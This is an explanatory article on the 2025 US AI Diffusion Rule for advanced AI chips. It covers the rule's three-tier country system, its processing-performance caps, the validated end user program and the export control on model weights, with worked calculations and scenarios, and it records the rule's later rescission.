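# Allied country tiers in the 2025 US AI diffusion rule and its rescission

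## US chip export controls and allied countries before 2025

On January 15, 2025, the US Commerce Department published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, exempted 18 allies from most of that requirement, and capped sales to most other countries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule in response to complaints from the technology industry and other countries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when the department formally rescinded it in a new rule on remote access to chips, described in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access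 To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. Unlike most US regulations, these controls can bind a company in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi, partly because of a 2018 statute and partly because many of the world's chip-making tools come from the United States.

### How a US rule reaches a buyer abroad

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) draws its export control powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) says the Act allows BIS to keep a list of controlled items, prohibit unauthorized shipments of them, require licenses, and take any other necessary step that the law does not prohibit. BIS sets out the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations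 (EAR). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that the Commerce Department also has exclusive responsibility for investigating and enforcing criminal and civil violations.

When an export requires a license, the exporter must apply to BIS for permission unless it meets the conditions of a license exception, which lets it ship without applying. A license requirement still allows the exports that BIS approves, so its practical effect depends on how long BIS takes to answer and on its review policy, which can be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case judgment.

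Besides exports from the United States, the Act covers reexports, which are shipments of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a single foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a December 2024 rule mostly about chip-making machines, explains that a transfer is a change of end use or end user. Moving a machine from a warehouse in Dresden to the nearby plant that ordered it is therefore not a transfer. If the plant later sells the machine to a neighboring company, that is a transfer, and the seller may need a US license even though both companies are German.

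Many advanced AI chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia, the leading designer, has its chips made in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates such chips through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, foreign-made goods are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if they are the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. BIS writes separate versions of the rule for particular combinations of goods, destinations and users, but a version that applies to chips covers nearly all of them. For one of its December 2024 controls, BIS presumed from supply-chain data that any chip has passed through at least one American tool.

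US export controls sort destinations into lettered country groups. D:1 covers countries of national security concern, D:4 covers countries of concern over missile technology, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The chip rules name Macau separately and treat it like a D:5 country. Groups A:5 and A:6 cover US partners, with the closest allies in A:5. A country can be in both a D group and an A group, as Israel is, and in the chip rules the A listing takes precedence.

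Export controls based only on destination are easy to evade. In its October 2023 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) cited public reporting that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centers outside China. BIS therefore applied the China controls to any company that has its headquarters in China, or whose ultimate parent does, wherever the chips are going. The same test applies to Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5. The controls thus cover a cloud provider in Frankfurt with a parent headquartered in Hangzhou, even though Germany is a close US ally. Before 2025, this was the main way a US chip rule could block a sale inside an allied country.

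### Measuring a chip

The rules need a number for how powerful a chip is. Since October 2023 that number has been total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. Chipmakers count each of these as two operations in their data sheets, so the formula includes a factor of 2. In practice, TPP is the data-sheet speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the inputs. BIS sums this over all the processing units on the chip and, if the chip runs at several bit lengths, uses the highest result.

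There is one trap. Many AI chips can skip over zeros in the data, a feature called sparsity, and makers like to advertise the faster speed that results. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts only the speed without it. For the H100, the Nvidia data-center chip that served for several years as the industry's workhorse, Nvidia gives 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That is the figure with sparsity, and the University of Tübingen's *H100*, a specification page for the university's own cluster, confirms that the speed without it is half. The calculation for one H100 (the SXM version, used in large servers) is then:

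1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

One H100 therefore has a TPP of about 15,800. The 8-bit figures give the same result, because the speed doubles as the bit length halves. The main threshold in the October 2023 rule is a TPP of 4,800, or 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. An H100 has more than three times that. Later rules add up TPP across whole orders and data centers, and dividing such a total by 15,800 gives a rough number of H100s.

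The 2023 rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. Without it, a buyer could have combined many small chips, each under the threshold, to match the performance of the chips BIS had restricted. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 therefore falls under the strictest control if its density is 5.92 or more.

### The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

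BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. They covered exports to China and Macau, so allied companies did not need a license to buy chips for their own use. But BIS also added two foreign direct product rules that affected allied suppliers. Under these rules, a factory in Taiwan or South Korea needed a US license to make certain advanced chips for Chinese customers. BIS also required "US persons", including American citizens living abroad, to get a license before supporting advanced chip production in China, even when no American goods were involved.

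The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments only after it had issued the rule, and received 43. Some commenters noted that many foreign employers do not record which of their staff are US persons. Others warned that the burden on companies reexporting goods would lead them to design American parts out of their products. This second concern has come up with every later extension of the controls, since a rule that depends on American content covers fewer goods when buyers find substitutes. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls creating an uneven playing field for US companies, but it widened the controls the same day.

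The October 2023 rule extended the license requirement for the most powerful data-center chips to every destination in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. Nvidia (2023) told its investors that the affected countries included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, but not Israel, and that the affected products ranged from the A100 and H100 down to the RTX 4090, a card for gaming PCs. BIS said it wanted to stop chips from being diverted to China through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC", but it did not accuse the newly covered countries of misusing chips.

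BIS reviewed license applications for these third countries with a presumption of approval, or a presumption of denial if the buyer failed the headquarters test. It also created a license exception, Notified Advanced Computing, for somewhat weaker data-center chips and for powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers. Exporters using it had to notify BIS in advance only for shipments to Macau or a D:5 country. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, a chip under the rule needs a regular license, qualifies for the exception, or is not controlled.

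On paper, then, a data center in Riyadh could still expect to get its H100s. But Nvidia warned in the same filing that it had no assurance that the government would grant any license or act on an application in a timely manner. A presumption of approval commits BIS to very little on timing, and a buyer planning a large data center needs to know when its chips will arrive.

The Gulf had come under licensing before the rule existed. In August 2023, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to obtain licenses for some A100 and H100 sales to certain customers and regions, including some countries in the Middle East. Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips to some countries* reported that it was unclear from the filing which countries these were. The new rule was to take effect on November 17, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the controls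 on its strongest data-center chips applied immediately, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported. BIS can act by notifying a single supplier, and a foreign government may learn of the change from that supplier's stock-market filings.

Under the 2023 rule, Polish, Portuguese and Swiss companies could buy any quantity of chips without a license, just as German and Japanese companies could, because their countries were in none of the three D groups. The AI Diffusion Rule ended this equal treatment by naming only 18 allies.

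### Approving a data center in advance

Licensing chip exports to third countries created a practical problem for large data centers, which take delivery over months or years and could need a separate application for each order. BIS already had a program that could help, the validated end user (VEU) program, which lets suppliers ship to a company without a license for each delivery once BIS has approved it. The older approvals were narrow, each limited to the company, items and destinations named in its entry on the VEU list. The Chinese subsidiary of the chip designer AMD and a Shanghai chipmaker both had entries.

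On October 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened the program to data centers. Applicants had to describe their customers, their physical and digital security, and how they planned to use the chips. A committee of several US agencies reviewed each application, and approved operators had to file regular reports and admit US officials for on-site reviews. Data centers in the arms-embargoed countries could not apply. BIS justified the program by arguing that advanced AI could widen access to healthcare, education and food. It repeated the argument in January 2025, adding that such benefits depend on "validated entities operating under secure conditions".

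In its first form, the program only eased existing license requirements. It spared operators in places like the Gulf and Vietnam a series of license applications, but offered nothing to a data center in Germany or Japan, which needed no license. There was one kind of approval, and BIS had not yet tied it to national caps or split it by where the operator was headquartered. Operators that joined agreed to American security requirements and American inspectors inside their foreign data centers, and they had good reason to agree as long as the alternative was a license for every order. BIS could also revoke an approval, and it removed companies from the older part of the VEU list alongside its December 2024 rule on chipmaking equipment.

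### The machines, and the talks with the Netherlands and Japan

Advanced chips were easier for the United States to control than the machines that make them, because American companies design the best chips, while the machines come from several countries. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon are strong in other steps of chipmaking. The October 2022 rule restricted American toolmakers but did not stop their Dutch and Japanese competitors from selling machines to China, as long as they could do so without American goods or staff.

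The United States therefore negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan, and the three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan then put 23 kinds of chip-making equipment under its own export licensing from July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for advanced lithography machines from September. Neither government's rule named China. Each government wrote its controls under its own law and kept the decision on individual licenses. Negotiation took time, and Chinese chipmakers could keep ordering equipment for most of a year after October 2022. The resulting controls did not exactly match the US rules, but they had the consent of the countries where the machines are made, which US regulation could not have provided.

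In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned this cooperation into a standing arrangement for a group of advanced technologies. It placed new license requirements on them and created a license exception, Implemented Export Controls, for shipments to countries that had put matching controls on the same items. BIS's table of eligible countries lists Italy and the United Kingdom for metal 3D printers from September 6, 2024, Finland from September 17, Norway from November 1 and the Netherlands from December 2. Germany is not listed for those printers, but it qualified from the first day for certain electronics that work at very low temperatures. *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) records that BIS adjusted Japan's entries to match what Japan had implemented. Allied countries qualified for each item only after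 their governments had legislated matching controls, and their companies could then receive it under the exception.

### The list of 33 countries in December 2024

Chinese chipmakers kept buying foreign machines, and in December 2024 BIS extended its jurisdiction to those machines through two new foreign direct product rules. One covered certain advanced machines going to Macau or a D:5 country if they were made anywhere with American technology or contained a chip made with it. The other covered a wider set of equipment going to particular companies on the Entity List, the US register of foreign companies subject to special license requirements. BIS had marked these companies for their part in advanced chip production.

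It then exempted 33 countries, almost entirely from the first rule and largely from the second. They included most of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. A Dutch company shipping a machine from the Netherlands to China needed a Dutch license but not an American one, as long as it had no parent company in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said it chose these 33 countries because their governments belong to multilateral export control regimes, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods, and have the legal authority to control the key machines. The countries did not need to have adopted controls like the American ones. Membership does not fully explain the list, since South Korea belongs to Wassenaar and has a large equipment industry but was left off. Taiwan, which is outside Wassenaar, was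 also left off. Both were among the 18 allies a month later.

BIS also exempted shipments of advanced machines from countries off the list if they had "equivalent" controls. To qualify, a country had to include the item on its own control list and apply the same license review policy as the United States. An exporter unsure whether a country met the test could ask BIS for an opinion. The rule therefore applied two different standards of trust to allies, exempting Bulgaria because of what its government was able to do but requiring South Korea to match American policy before its shipments could be exempt.

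Company headquarters mattered here as well, this time in the allies' favor. A plant in Malaysia that shipped equipment to one of the marked Chinese companies needed a US license for only one category of equipment if it belonged to a Dutch group, but for nearly the whole range if it belonged to a South Korean group. The exemption covered only machines. In the same rule, BIS required licenses to send high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on, to Macau or a D:5 country, and it exempted no producing country. South Korean companies, which make most of that memory, instead got a license exception with conditions, open to exporters with headquarters in the United States or an A:5 country.

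### What was negotiated and what was imposed

Of these steps, only the Dutch and Japanese machine controls of 2023 were negotiated between governments. BIS imposed the chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023, the 2023 notices to Nvidia that first brought the Gulf under licensing, and the December 2024 list. Allied governments may well have lobbied for a place on that list, but it required nothing of the 33 countries in return, and BIS could remove the benefit by regulation. BIS also wrote the terms of the September 2024 license exception alone, though foreign governments decided whether to meet them. The data-center program was a kind of agreement between BIS and a company, on terms that BIS had set.

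The 2018 Act makes it very easy for the United States to impose export controls unilaterally, because it exempts them from the usual requirement that a regulation be proposed and opened to public comment before it takes effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued all three of its main chip rules, in 2022, 2023 and December 2024, as interim final rules, which take legal effect before the public comments on them. One commenter on the 2022 rule complained that BIS used to consult before publishing rules, except when it was carrying out controls already agreed in the multilateral regimes. BIS disputed this, saying that most of its earlier rules had also been direct final or interim final. It added that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment and parts.

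That argument is fair when the target is an adversary who will use the warning to stockpile. It is weaker for a rule that mainly affects friendly buyers, who have no reason to stockpile against a control they might have helped to write. Even so, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule as another interim final rule, with comments due on May 15, 2025, the day companies had to start complying. It had issued the December 2024 rule six weeks earlier, while still working through the comments on three previous rules.

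## January 2025: how the rule sorted countries and what each could buy

In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security made two amendments to require a license for chip sales to every country. The first extended the license requirement for chips in the strictest category of the 2023 rule, such as the H100, and for the boards and computers that contain them, from certain countries to the whole world. The second rewrote the foreign direct product rule for chips, replacing a list of country groups with "worldwide", so that an H100 made in Taiwan and sold to a buyer in Munich came under American jurisdiction.

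Some trade continued much as before. Slightly weaker data-center chips stayed under the 2023 rule and still needed no license for Germany or Poland. Gaming cards and other powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers already had an exception, which BIS extended to every country outside tier 3, so a shop in Lisbon could keep importing them. BIS also created an exception for private companies that develop, make or store chips. A factory in Malaysia could receive H100s to build into servers, as long as it kept records of every chip in and out, did not use them to train AI models and sold nothing to tier 3.

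Earlier rules were meant to keep even small numbers of chips from particular countries. With the January 2025 rule, BIS wanted to control where anyone could assemble the thousands of chips needed to train the most advanced models, because it expected those models to help their users build weapons and carry out cyberattacks. It argued that some risk of theft or diversion remained even with trustworthy buyers in allied countries that had strong export controls. A worldwide license requirement would also let BIS see where the chips were.

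BIS again cited the reporting on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries as evidence of diversion. That reporting is a good reason to seek more information about buyers, but a weaker reason to limit a Polish company with no Chinese owner, since the headquarters test already covered those subsidiaries. The limits on companies without Chinese owners depended on BIS's broader argument about large clusters.

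### The 18 allies

The list of exempt countries is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025). Twelve of the 18 allies are in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway, and the EU members France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other six are Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. The supplement also names the United States, which matters because BIS checked where a buyer's parent company was as well as where the chips were going. Without that entry, the Irish subsidiary of an American cloud company would have counted as a buyer from a non-exempt country.

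The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two criteria for the list. A country's government had to have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies, and the country had to have "an ecosystem that will enable and encourage firms to use advanced AI models" in ways that advanced the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. When BIS justified the same list later in the document, to explain the controls on AI models, it left out shared security interests and required only that the firms' activities promise significant economic benefits.

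BIS did not explain how any country had met or failed these criteria. A government can pass and enforce laws against diversion, but it cannot easily create an industry that uses frontier models in ways Washington approves of. BIS could add a country to the 18 by amending the supplement, but the rule included no way for a government to apply and no published standard for it to meet.

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list. Most of the rest, including Poland, Portugal and Austria, were in tier 2. Cyprus was in tier 3 because it is in Country Group D:5, as the law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). Switzerland and Israel were also in tier 2. Israel had been outside the October 2023 controls because it was in group A:6, but the new worldwide requirement had no exception for the A groups.

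Gibson Dunn observed that tier 2 put NATO and EU members together with countries that US licensing officials often treat as evasion risks. In the firm's view, the US believed that none of their governments had yet adopted controls on AI chips like those of tier 1. That is a plausible reading of the diversion criterion, though BIS did not say it about any particular country. It is also hard to reconcile with BIS's treatment of Bulgaria, Switzerland and Iceland. Six weeks before placing them under a cap on chips, BIS had exempted all three under the December 2024 machine controls because, it said, their governments could control sensitive equipment.

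### What an allied buyer had to sign

The rule exempted allies through a license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), another law firm's guide, concluded that the 18 countries faced effectively no export restrictions. That is a fair description of quantity, since the rule did not cap how many chips an allied company could buy, but the buyer had to accept conditions on what it did with the chips afterwards.

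The buyer first had to pass the headquarters test, which required the buyer, its headquarters and its ultimate parent all to be in listed countries. The test excluded companies from anywhere outside the list, whereas the 2023 version excluded only those tied to arms-embargoed countries. A Swiss bank's data center in London did not qualify, and neither did an Indian software company's data center in Sydney.

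A buyer that passed then had to sign a certification. The wording is in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy of the regulation in an online archive of AI laws. Unless BIS authorized it, the buyer agreed:

- not to send the chips to any use or user that US export rules prohibit;
- not to pass the chips to any company located outside the listed countries, or with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside them;
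- not to rent out the chips for training controlled AI models for such companies.

Whoever owned the chips had to sign the certification, and one signature covered all later deliveries. The seller had to obtain the certification before using the exception, tell the buyer how the chips were classified, and state in writing with each shipment that it was relying on the exception.

The certification had no end date. A Danish company replacing its H100s after four years could sell them to another Danish company, but it would need BIS's permission to sell them to a university in Portugal or to the Copenhagen office of a Brazilian bank. Before 2025, none of these sales would have needed a US license.

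The limit on renting was narrower, applying only to training models covered by the new control on model weights, which started at 10²⁶ training operations. A French cloud provider could still rent chips to a Polish start-up to run models or train smaller ones. The limit's exact scope was somewhat unclear. In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described a ban on renting out access "sufficient to train" a controlled model, but in the certification the buyer promised only not to provide access for training one. A provider that rented a very large cluster to a foreign customer for other work might have violated the first version while complying with the second.

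Sellers kept the signed certifications from most buyers. A seller had to send the certification to BIS before the first shipment only if the buyer was receiving chips with a cumulative TPP of 253 million, equal to 16,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. However, an earlier paragraph of the exception required sellers to submit every certification, and the reporting paragraph did not specify the period over which to total purchases. BIS's explanation mentioned only "certain large orders", so 253 million TPP was presumably the intended trigger.

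### Caps for most other countries

Buyers in tier 2 generally needed a license for anything beyond a small order. AGORA's copy of the regulation gives each country an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. BIS would presume approval of applications until the licensed chips reached that total, and then follow a policy of denial. Gibson Dunn's summary table instead lists a presumption of denial above the cap, which an applicant can try to overcome. BIS's wording is stricter and leaves applicants little room to argue.

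The cap comes to about 50,000 H100s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

The White House used the same round number in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its fact sheet on the rule, and described the cap as enough to serve foreign governments, healthcare providers and other local businesses. Because BIS set the cap in computing power, a country buying newer chips would get fewer of them, for example half as many if each was twice as powerful as an H100.

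BIS gave every tier 2 country the same default allocation of 790 million TPP, without adjusting for population, economic size or the chips a country already had. India, with 1.4 billion people, got the same amount as Iceland, with fewer than half a million. Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward the allocation, which favored countries that had bought early.

The allocation was cumulative through 2027 and did not renew each year. A country that licensed 40,000 H100s in 2025 could license about 10,000 more through the end of 2027. Chips that broke, went missing or were resold abroad no longer counted against the total. BIS planned to review the allocations for later years with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but it published no figures beyond 2027, so a company planning a data center for 2028 did not know what the limit would be.

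The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not divide a country's allocation among its buyers, so companies could have an incentive to apply early and keep others out. BIS limited this by requiring each applicant to attach a purchase order or an equally firm contract, which could be conditional on the license being granted. BIS would generally license only the quantity in the order, and the license would last one year instead of the usual four.

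Only licensed chips counted toward a country's allocation. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a page of answers to common questions, BIS counted them against the "host country", where the data center was. A German company's licensed chips in Warsaw would have used up part of Poland's allocation. Chips for data-center companies that BIS had approved in advance had separate limits instead. BIS also promised to publish a tally for each country. Its page carries an update dated February 10, 2025.

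BIS began counting sales against country allocations on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to follow the new license requirement until May 15. A February sale to Saudi Arabia counted against the Saudi allocation because it already needed a license under the 2023 rule, while a February sale to Poland needed no license and, on the regulation's wording, did not count. Polish buyers therefore had four months to buy without limit, and shipments already on their way on May 15 had until June 16 to arrive.

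### Raising a cap through government assurances

A government could have its country's cap raised by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP or about 100,000 H100s, if it assured the United States that it would protect advanced chips in a way consistent with US national security interests. BIS would then add the country to a second part of Supplement No. 5. That part listed no countries when BIS published the rule, and it was still empty in the version dated January 24, 2025.

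BIS did not publish a model agreement or a list of what a government had to promise. The White House gave slightly more detail, saying the arrangements would align a country's export control, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States. The regulation does not list clean energy among its conditions for an increase. A foreign ministry reading both documents would have known the most its country could gain, but only roughly what it had to do in return.

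The Departments of State and Commerce could open talks with a foreign government on their own, but a company could also prompt them to. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked any company that wanted chips beyond its country's cap to say so in its license application and to give contact details for the relevant officials in that country's government.

The assurances were the only part of the country system that required negotiation. BIS had set the maximum cap in advance, so even a country that agreed to every assurance would still have had a cap, while Germany had no cap and had given no new assurances under the rule.

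### Small orders

A separate exception, Low Processing Performance, let any buyer outside tier 3 receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, provided that neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent was in tier 3. According to Morrison Foerster, the White House estimated this at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, and the limit also equals about 1,700 H100s. A university or hospital would rarely need more. BIS described the quantity as well below what it takes to train the most advanced models.

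The limit applied to the whole corporate group, since the regulation defined the buyer as the ultimate parent that owns the chips. A company could not set up ten subsidiaries and buy 1,700 H100s for each. The chips also had to come directly from the exporter. BIS excluded sales through distributors and transfers within a country, which was awkward for smaller customers, who often buy from local resellers.

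The paperwork was heavier than for an allied company buying the same number of chips. The buyer had to certify that it had not reached the yearly limit, and tell BIS once it did. The exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of the shipment, and notify BIS beforehand if the shipment was around 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s). These shipments needed no license, so they did not count toward the country's cap.

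### Tier 3

BIS kept its existing policy for Macau and the countries in group D:5, including China, Russia and Iran. It reviewed applications for the most powerful chips with a presumption of denial if the buyer was located in one of these countries or had its headquarters or ultimate parent there. These buyers could not use the allies' exemption or the low-volume exception. They could still receive some less powerful chips, and powerful chips not meant for data centers, if the exporter notified BIS at least 25 days beforehand.

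The AI Diffusion Rule did change the legal basis for the headquarters test, which BIS had introduced in November 2023 through a separate control on end users. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the rule moved the test for the most powerful chips into the new worldwide license requirement. For those chips, the older restriction on Chinese-owned data centers abroad then depended on the same provision as the new restriction on everyone else.

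### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. BIS required a license to export unpublished weights if training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more, reasoning that weights are easy to copy and that a thief could remove a model's safeguards. Using a model over the internet needed no new license, so customers in Warsaw could keep using an American chatbot.

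The threshold gives a way to check the chip limits against BIS's aims. TPP divided by 16 is a cluster's theoretical speed at 16 bits, in trillions of operations per second. For a full country cap:

790,000,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 49.4 million trillion operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (4.94 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.03 million seconds, or 23 days

The same calculation for the other quantities gives:

| Quantity in the rule | TPP | H100s | Days to 10²⁶ operations at peak speed |
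|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume limit, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 688 |
| Report on an allied buyer | 253 million | 16,000 | 73 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 23 |
| Country cap with the full increase | 1,580 million | 100,000 | 12 |

Real training runs operate well below peak speed and take perhaps two or three times as long. The low-volume limit did what BIS wanted, since a buyer with one year's allowance would need years to train a controlled model. The country cap was looser than it looks, because a company that obtained most of a country's allocation and put it in a single cluster could have reached the threshold within a few months. But BIS expected the leading developers to build clusters many times larger by the end of the decade, so a fixed cap would have left tier 2 countries further behind each year.

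BIS did not control published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open model, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. At the time, BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Allied companies got an exemption here too, but on different terms. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in tier 1 could receive controlled weights anywhere outside tier 3, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. A German company could therefore hold an American model's weights at its own site in Warsaw, while a Polish company needed a license to hold them even in Berlin.

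In exchange, the facility storing the weights had to meet American standards for data-center security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, which were due to apply from January 2026. This condition applied equally in Frankfurt and Warsaw. An allied company had only to sign a certification to buy chips at home, but it had to meet these standards to receive the most advanced American model weights there.

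The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two conflicting accounts in the rule of how it would treat license applications for model weights. It first announced a presumption of denial for every application, then, a page later, a presumption of approval for the 18 allies. The regulatory text applied the presumption of denial only to recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent outside the listed countries, which fits the second account.

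The control also covered models developed in allied countries. BIS added a foreign direct product rule for weights, which applied when a developer abroad trained a model on chips under US jurisdiction. A French company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in France would have needed a US license to send the weights to a Brazilian customer. Gibson Dunn expected few closed models to fall outside the new rule, given how much chipmaking depends on American technology. The firm doubted that BIS could enforce the rule and thought it unclear whether foreign developers would learn of the US claim of jurisdiction or accept it.

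BIS also warned American cloud companies to treat it as a red flag if the US subsidiary of a company from outside the 18 allies rented their computers to train a controlled model. The provider had to ask whether the customer meant to send the weights abroad and, if so, either apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A Swiss drug company training a very large model in Virginia would have had to answer this question, even though no chip had left the United States.

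### An order of 5,000 chips

Suppose that three companies each want 5,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 79 million, after May 15, 2025.

A German company building in Germany passes the headquarters test. Once it signs the certification, the chips can ship. The order is far below 253 million TPP, so the seller does not have to send the form to BIS. If the company later orders another 15,000 H100s, the seller must first send the form to BIS, but the company needs no license and faces no cap.

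A Polish company that wanted 5,000 H100s for use in Poland could get about 1,700 a year under the low-volume exception. It would reach 5,000 in the third calendar year, when the first chips might be out of date. To get them all at once, it would need a license and a purchase order. BIS would presume approval if Poland's allocation had room. The order would use a tenth of that allocation, which had to last until the end of 2027. The company could also apply for approval as a data-center company, which had its own security conditions and limits.

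The same Polish company building in Germany fails the headquarters test, even if it sets up a German subsidiary, because its ultimate parent is still in Warsaw. It needs a license for anything beyond the low-volume limit. It is unclear how BIS would treat the application, because two provisions in AGORA's text of the regulation fit. Under one, BIS presumes approval, with no cap, for chips going "to or within" a listed country, which includes Germany. Under the other, BIS applies the capped policy to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent outside the list, and this company has both in Poland.

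If the cap did apply, it is unclear which country's allocation the chips would use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted licensed chips against the country hosting the data center, but Germany had no allocation. Counting them against Poland's allocation would mean that a data center in Germany reduced the number of chips available to hospitals and universities in Poland. Neither the regulation nor BIS's published answers settled this, so the company would have had to apply and wait for BIS to decide.

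## January 2025: the security conditions for data centers

A company in tier 2 that wanted a large data center could seek advance approval under the validated end user (VEU) program instead of competing for a share of its country's cap. The AI Diffusion Rule split the program in two. A universal VEU could build in many countries under a single approval, and a national VEU could build in one named country. Both had to accept the conditions in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR, which covered ownership, equipment, buildings, staff and reporting in 19 paragraphs.

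### Who could apply, and for where

Only companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or one of the 18 allies could get universal approval. An approved company could receive chips at data centers anywhere outside tier 3. According to AGORA's copy of the regulation, BIS would decide complete applications within 30 days "as appropriate" and would impose no conditions beyond those in Supplement No. 10. The company had to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips went to a new site.

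Paragraph 5 of the supplement limited the promise of a single approval. BIS asked for 60 days' notice before a universal VEU moved chips between countries or built in a new one, and it kept the right to require a license for the move or set additional conditions for entering the country. An American company planning a site in Vietnam therefore could not be sure its one approval would be enough.

Companies from anywhere outside tier 3 could apply for the national approval, with a separate application for each country. Gibson Dunn describes it as an approval for tier 2 companies, which had the most use for it, but BIS's wording also includes allied companies. National VEUs could also build in allied countries. This gave a clearer route to the Polish company that wanted 5,000 H100s in Germany and could not tell which licensing policy applied to it. But BIS set no deadline for deciding national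 applications, and it could add requirements depending on the risks of the location.

The owner of the chips had to apply for the VEU authorization. If another company operated the chips, that company needed an authorization too, and the regulation required the operator's to be universal if the owner's was. An American cloud company could not use its universal authorization to place its chips with an Emirati operator, because Emirati companies were not eligible for universal authorizations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation of the rule was less strict and required only that both companies have "a VEU authorization".

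### How much a national VEU could install

BIS gave each national VEU an allocation for each country in which it held an approval. The allocations were cumulative limits on what the company could have installed there, so an operator with 60,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2025 could add 20,000 in the third.

| Quarter | Total allowed (TPP) | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 633 million | 40,000 |
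| 2025, second | 949.5 million | 60,000 |
| 2025, third | 1,266 million | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| 2026, first | 1,899 million | 120,000 |
| 2026, second | 2,690.25 million | 170,000 |
| 2026, third | 3,481.5 million | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Every figure is a multiple of 15,825 TPP, close to the 15,832 calculated earlier for one H100, so BIS presumably chose round numbers of H100s and converted them. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Harithas (2025) calculates that 320,000 H100s equal about 141,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 84,000 of the later GB300s.

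These chips did not count toward the country cap, and BIS set no limit on the number of national VEUs in a country. Ten approved companies in India could have held 3.2 million H100s there by 2027, while all Indian buyers without approval shared a cap of about 50,000. BIS wrote that it wanted the country caps to encourage companies to qualify for VEU status. This suggests that the caps were partly a way to get companies to accept the security conditions for their data centers, and that a country's actual limit depended on how many companies BIS would approve.

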